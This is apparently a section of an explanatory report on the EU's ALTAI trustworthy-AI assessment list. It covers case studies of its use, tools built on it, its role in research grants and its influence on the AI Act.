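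ALTAI has no pass mark either. A team can see that it rated itself lower on transparency than on privacy, but it cannot tell whether either rating is good enough. The scores also don't account for how much harm a system could do. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham argue that the same score might be acceptable for software that allocates seats on an aircraft but alarming for software that helps fly it. They wanted organisations to be able to compare themselves with others of similar size or in the same field.

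A single threshold would not have solved this, and the experts would have had trouble setting one. McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, found many established measures for fairness but much less developed criteria for the other six requirements. A pass mark would also have given companies a reason to rate themselves generously, and they have little reason to do so while the results stay private. An outside check would not have required a common score, since an auditor can test whether a procedure works without grading the whole system. ALTAI includes a question on whether independent third parties can audit the system, but an organisation can answer yes without inviting anyone to audit it.

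## Who used ALTAI and who passed it by

Nobody knows how many organisations have used ALTAI. Companies do not have to use it or tell anyone if they do, and the results stay private. Neither the Commission nor the Cork team behind the web tool appears to have published figures for visits or completed assessments, and no survey seems to have measured how many companies have heard of ALTAI. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* includes it, which helps people find it but does not show that anyone has used it.

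Wider figures suggest that few companies assess their AI in this way. According to Altiorem's *Responsible AI in practice*, a summary of a global dataset from 2025, 72% of companies do not report any impact assessment for AI. Of those that do, only 7% carry out human rights impact assessments, which is about 2% of all the companies. A Thomson Reuters article states that the 72% "do not conduct" assessments, but a company may carry one out without reporting it. The figures also cover companies outside Europe, which had less reason to know about ALTAI.

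Most of the direct evidence comes from researchers who applied the list and wrote about it. They probably had more time and patience for it than a typical company would. A firm that used ALTAI privately would leave no public record, whether it corrected a fault or gave up early.

### A pedestrian braking system

In 2021, Borg and colleagues applied ALTAI to SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes a car when a pedestrian is in its path. A radar first scans for objects the car is about to hit. If a collision is less than four seconds away, the software passes a camera image to a neural network, and the car brakes if the network detects a pedestrian. A separate check, the "safety cage", rejects images that differ too much from the training data and returns control to the driver.

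Two students at Lund University drafted the answers, two researchers refined them with ethics in mind, and four people from an engineering firm reviewed the result. Because they answered on behalf of an invented supplier, "Company X", many of the answers describe what a supplier could do rather than what one had done. The study is a good test of whether the questions make sense for such a product, but it cannot show whether a real company would act on them.

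Most of the questions applied. The team set aside the following groups:

| Questions set aside | The team's reason |
|---|---|
| Confusion between human and machine, attachment, addiction | The driver deals with the car as a whole, not with SMIRK |
| Telling users about benefits and limitations | The carmaker has to do this |
| Accessibility | The carmaker designs the dashboard and warning signals |
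| Environment, work, society and democracy | One braking system has only a marginal effect |
| Redress | The driver remains responsible |

The reason for setting aside redress is the weakest. A driver's legal responsibility does not settle what the supplier owes to someone hurt because its software failed. The team itself thought the main hazard was braking for a pedestrian who was not there, since another car could then hit the braking car from behind. In that case the driver would have done nothing wrong, and a question about redress would be very relevant.

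Borg and colleagues concluded that the usual safety and security certification for cars would cover much of ALTAI. The list seems to have added more on fairness. The team planned to test the network for bias and to consult groups representing children, older people, wheelchair users and ethnic minorities about the training data. Deciding what fairness meant was harder, because ALTAI requires a definition but doesn't propose one.

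Their three recommendations, for versions by stage, adaptations by field and less redundancy, largely repeated complaints from the pilot.

### Researchers who decided the questions did not apply

The Human Brain Project, a ten-year EU research programme with more than 500 researchers, used ALTAI because ethics reviewers in January 2021 required it to explain how its AI systems met the criteria for trustworthiness and referred it to the list. For *Assessing the ethical and social concerns of artificial intelligence in neuroinformatics research*, Stahl and Leach (2022) turned the questions into an online survey and analysed 115 responses.

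Only 14 respondents reached the ethical questions. The survey ended early for the 75 who said they did not work with AI and for another 26 who said their AI was not "significant". The survey defined significant AI as AI designed to interact with humans in a way that may affect individuals or society. Many of these answers were no doubt correct, since most of the project was not about AI. But respondents were often unsure whether their work fell under the definition, and a researcher who wrongly answered no would not see the questions about bias or safety.

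Eight of the 14 thought that faults, attacks or misuse could make their system harmful, and 13 kept records of its development. When asked how they handled a risk, many assigned responsibility for it to someone else. Some said that a clinician would make the final decision, and others said that everything depended on the eventual application. One respondent, whose team had no ethical mechanism in place, wrote that they were training a neural network and had "No ethical concerns".

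The way Stahl and Leach ran the survey probably made such answers more common. Each researcher filled it in alone, although ALTAI recommends a mixed team, in which a lawyer or a future user could have challenged that reply. Stahl and Leach expected other research projects to do the same, because it is tempting to send a list of questions to individual experts. Stahl and Leach also did not carry out a separate fundamental rights impact assessment.

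Researchers developing a basic method cannot foresee every use of it, even with better teamwork. Stahl and Leach found little guidance in ALTAI on how likely a harm must be before it deserves attention. They suggested that a collection of past cases could help with these judgements, but found no mechanism for gathering users' experience of the list.

### Four scores for one shopping tool

A trial published in September 2026 shows how much the results can depend on who fills in the list. In *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud studied a Norwegian website for buying and selling used goods. The company had bought a standard AI component that recommends products to shoppers. Each researcher assessed it alone, and two senior employees of the company completed a fourth assessment together.

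Transparency scores ranged from zero, given by one researcher, to about 4, given by the company. Yet the company's senior staff could not answer several questions about how the component worked, and its technical lead explained that they had bought "standard off-the-shelf products". The company's high score may reflect openness towards customers rather than knowledge of the software, but the chart does not show which. The four assessments were closest on technical robustness and safety, where all the scores were low.

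The web tool made this worse because it has no "don't know" option, so the researchers had to guess when they lacked information. It counted guesses the same as answers based on evidence. The researchers chose not to seek the vendor's confidential documents because they wanted to work with what a buyer normally has. Those documents might have brought the scores closer, but people could still have disagreed about what counts as fair.

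The company called the exercise "Very little useful" for judging the component, saying the questions suited firms that develop their own algorithms. One recommendation was to install a stop button, which makes little sense for a list of suggested products. Tokas and colleagues still found that the process helped them notice and discuss risks. They concluded that ALTAI works best for systems built in-house, or bought from a supplier who discloses everything. This is a single case, but the limitation is serious because the experts also wrote ALTAI for deployers, many of whom buy their AI.

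### Tools and methods built on the list

Several groups thought ALTAI was worth keeping but not sufficient by itself. Gavornik, Podroužek and colleagues (2022), in *Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, drew on assessments that the Kempelen Institute, a Slovak research centre, had led for AI teams. They recommended ALTAI as the core of an ethical assessment, with three additions:

- a map of everyone the system affects, including people who never use it, showing how much each group could gain or lose and how aware it is of this
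- a map of where the data come from and where they go
- a table that rates each risk by likelihood and impact and pairs it with a countermeasure

The Slovak researchers' table for a facial recognition system shows why the last addition helps. One risk was that people would have no choice but to let the system identify them. The researchers rated this 5 out of 5 for likelihood and 4 for impact, and their countermeasure was a separate entrance for those who prefer conventional access. ALTAI's own advice includes sentences such as "Establish mechanisms to ensure fairness in your AI system", which leave a team to work out what to build. However, the researchers' evidence is their own experience, and they did not compare teams that used the additions with teams that used ALTAI alone.

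To address the same difficulty, a joint working group of six EU research projects, formed in April 2022, wrote a guide with extra explanations and practical examples. AI4Europe's *ALTAI assessment tailoring approach* presents the guide as help for small companies, "or even big firms", that struggle to put the list into practice.

The coalition AI4Belgium, which had sent feedback during the pilot, planned its own version. AI4Belgium's *Kick-off AI Ethics Assessement Tool Project* announces an online tool for public services, health and human resources, with more concrete questions specific to each field. The coalition decided on this after hearing from its members, and a Belgian secretary of state opened the first meeting.

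A team at the Dutch interior ministry (MinBZK) later examined what is very probably the same tool. *Research of tools for Transparency of Algorithmic Decision making* describes an "AI Assessment Tool" from Belgium that builds on ALTAI and whose code is public, unlike that of the EU's web tool. The Dutch team does not mention AI4Belgium, but the name, the basis in ALTAI and the Belgian government funding all match.

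The Dutch team liked the Belgian tool, which made the list easier to use, as a place to fill in questionnaires and record discussions. But the ministry was looking for software that could also test an algorithm's performance and bias, and the Belgian tool cannot do that. MinBZK gave it zero on three of the five highest-priority functions: running technical tests, choosing between them, and producing reports in a standard format that other software can read. The reviewers also noted that few outsiders had contributed to the code.

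More recent research treats ALTAI as a common reference. Amengual-Alcover, Jaume-i-Capó and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, built it into a method for checking health systems, with the relevant requirements considered at each phase. They propose using ALTAI to assess legal compliance as well as ethics, but it is not suited to the legal part, since the expert group said it does not provide legal advice.

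Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, called ALTAI a significant step but objected that most of its questions need only a yes or no. They prefer an "assurance case", which takes far more work than a questionnaire but lets experts or regulators examine the developer's argument. In this method, which comes from aviation and other safety-critical fields, the developer makes a specific claim and supports it with evidence. A developer of recruitment software, for example, would have to support a claim of fairness with test results.

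### Research grants

ALTAI's clearest official role was in EU research funding. The European Commission's guide for grant applicants, *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021), "strongly" encourages projects that develop or use AI to work with the list. Applicants must also explain, among other things, how they will avoid bias and keep decisions under human control. Ethics experts from outside the applicant's organisation then screen the proposal and read its account of the risks, but they may not see the ALTAI results.

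The Commission worded this encouragement as temporary advice for the period before the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Elsewhere, the guide refers applicants to ALTAI for "further detailed requirements" without an end date. *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (Fernandez-Ranada, 2026), a set of slides for a meeting on the Horizon Europe research programme, still directs applicants to the 2021 guide but does not mention ALTAI. Applicants who follow the slides to the guide will therefore find ALTAI there, along with advice that has partly expired.

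### From the pilot to the AI Act

The pilot's most visible influence was on legislation. In its February 2020 White Paper, the Commission reported a key result of the pilot: existing law already reflected several of the seven requirements, but in many sectors it did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. This fits the published complaints about overlap with existing law, which mainly concerned privacy and technical robustness. The White Paper then proposed legal requirements for high-risk AI on training data, record-keeping, information, robustness and human oversight.

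All of these returned in the Commission's proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. In the explanatory memorandum, the Commission traced the proposed duties for high-risk systems to the Ethics Guidelines. It also credited ALTAI with making the requirements operational in the pilot, although the participants had tested the earlier list. The Commission described the proposed duties as a state-of-the-art minimum and said many careful companies already met them. Gavornik and colleagues understood it to have recognised ALTAI, rather than the duties, as that minimum for the official check on high-risk systems.

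The pilot probably influenced the content of the law more than the decision to legislate. Von der Leyen had promised legislation before the pilot ended, and the experts had included transparency and human oversight in their requirements before anyone tested the list. The pilot could add evidence about where existing rules fell short, but outsiders cannot check that evidence without the survey results. ALTAI came out five months after the White Paper, too late to affect the duties first chosen there.

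The final Act made parts of most of the requirements mandatory for high-risk systems, such as those for selecting job applicants or assessing borrowers.

| Requirement | Main duties for high-risk systems | Examples of what remains voluntary or falls under other law |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to oversee the system and intervene | Checks for attachment and addiction |
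| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Parts of the list beyond these duties |
| Privacy and data governance | Suitable, well-managed data | Privacy, mainly under the GDPR |
| Transparency | Technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for deployers | Surveys of whether users understand decisions |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in data, accessibility | Diverse design teams, wider participation |
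| Societal and environmental well-being | No general duty | Reducing environmental impact |
| Accountability | Quality management, conformity assessment, incident reporting | Ethics boards |

Recital 27, in the Act's non-binding introduction, lists the seven requirements as ethical principles that should inform voluntary codes of conduct. Article 95 provides for these codes, which may cover the EU's ethical guidelines, environmental sustainability and inclusive design, among other subjects. Stahl and Leach had expected ALTAI to figure prominently in future regulation, but Recital 27 refers only to the guidelines and the requirements, not to ALTAI.

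Some of ALTAI's questions now have legal force. The Act requires certain deployers, including public bodies, to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system, and to notify a supervisory authority of the results. A city that wants AI to decide who receives essential public benefits could therefore no longer skip the assessment or keep the results to itself. Many providers of high-risk systems may still assess their own compliance, but they must keep documentation that authorities can demand, and they face penalties if they break the rules.

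Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Until then, companies can still use ALTAI to prepare, though they will have to work out for themselves which questions correspond to a coming duty.

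The AI Act has not removed the need for practical help. *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, draws on interviews with people who develop, sell and use AI in areas such as asylum, education and employment. More than five years after ALTAI appeared, the agency called practical guidance on the Act "much-needed" and warned that the broad definitions of AI and of high-risk systems could create loopholes. The Human Brain Project survey had a similar weakness, as 101 of its 115 respondents left before the ethical questions because of how they classified their own work. Under the Act, a company still makes the first judgement about how to classify its system, though it risks a penalty if it gets this wrong.
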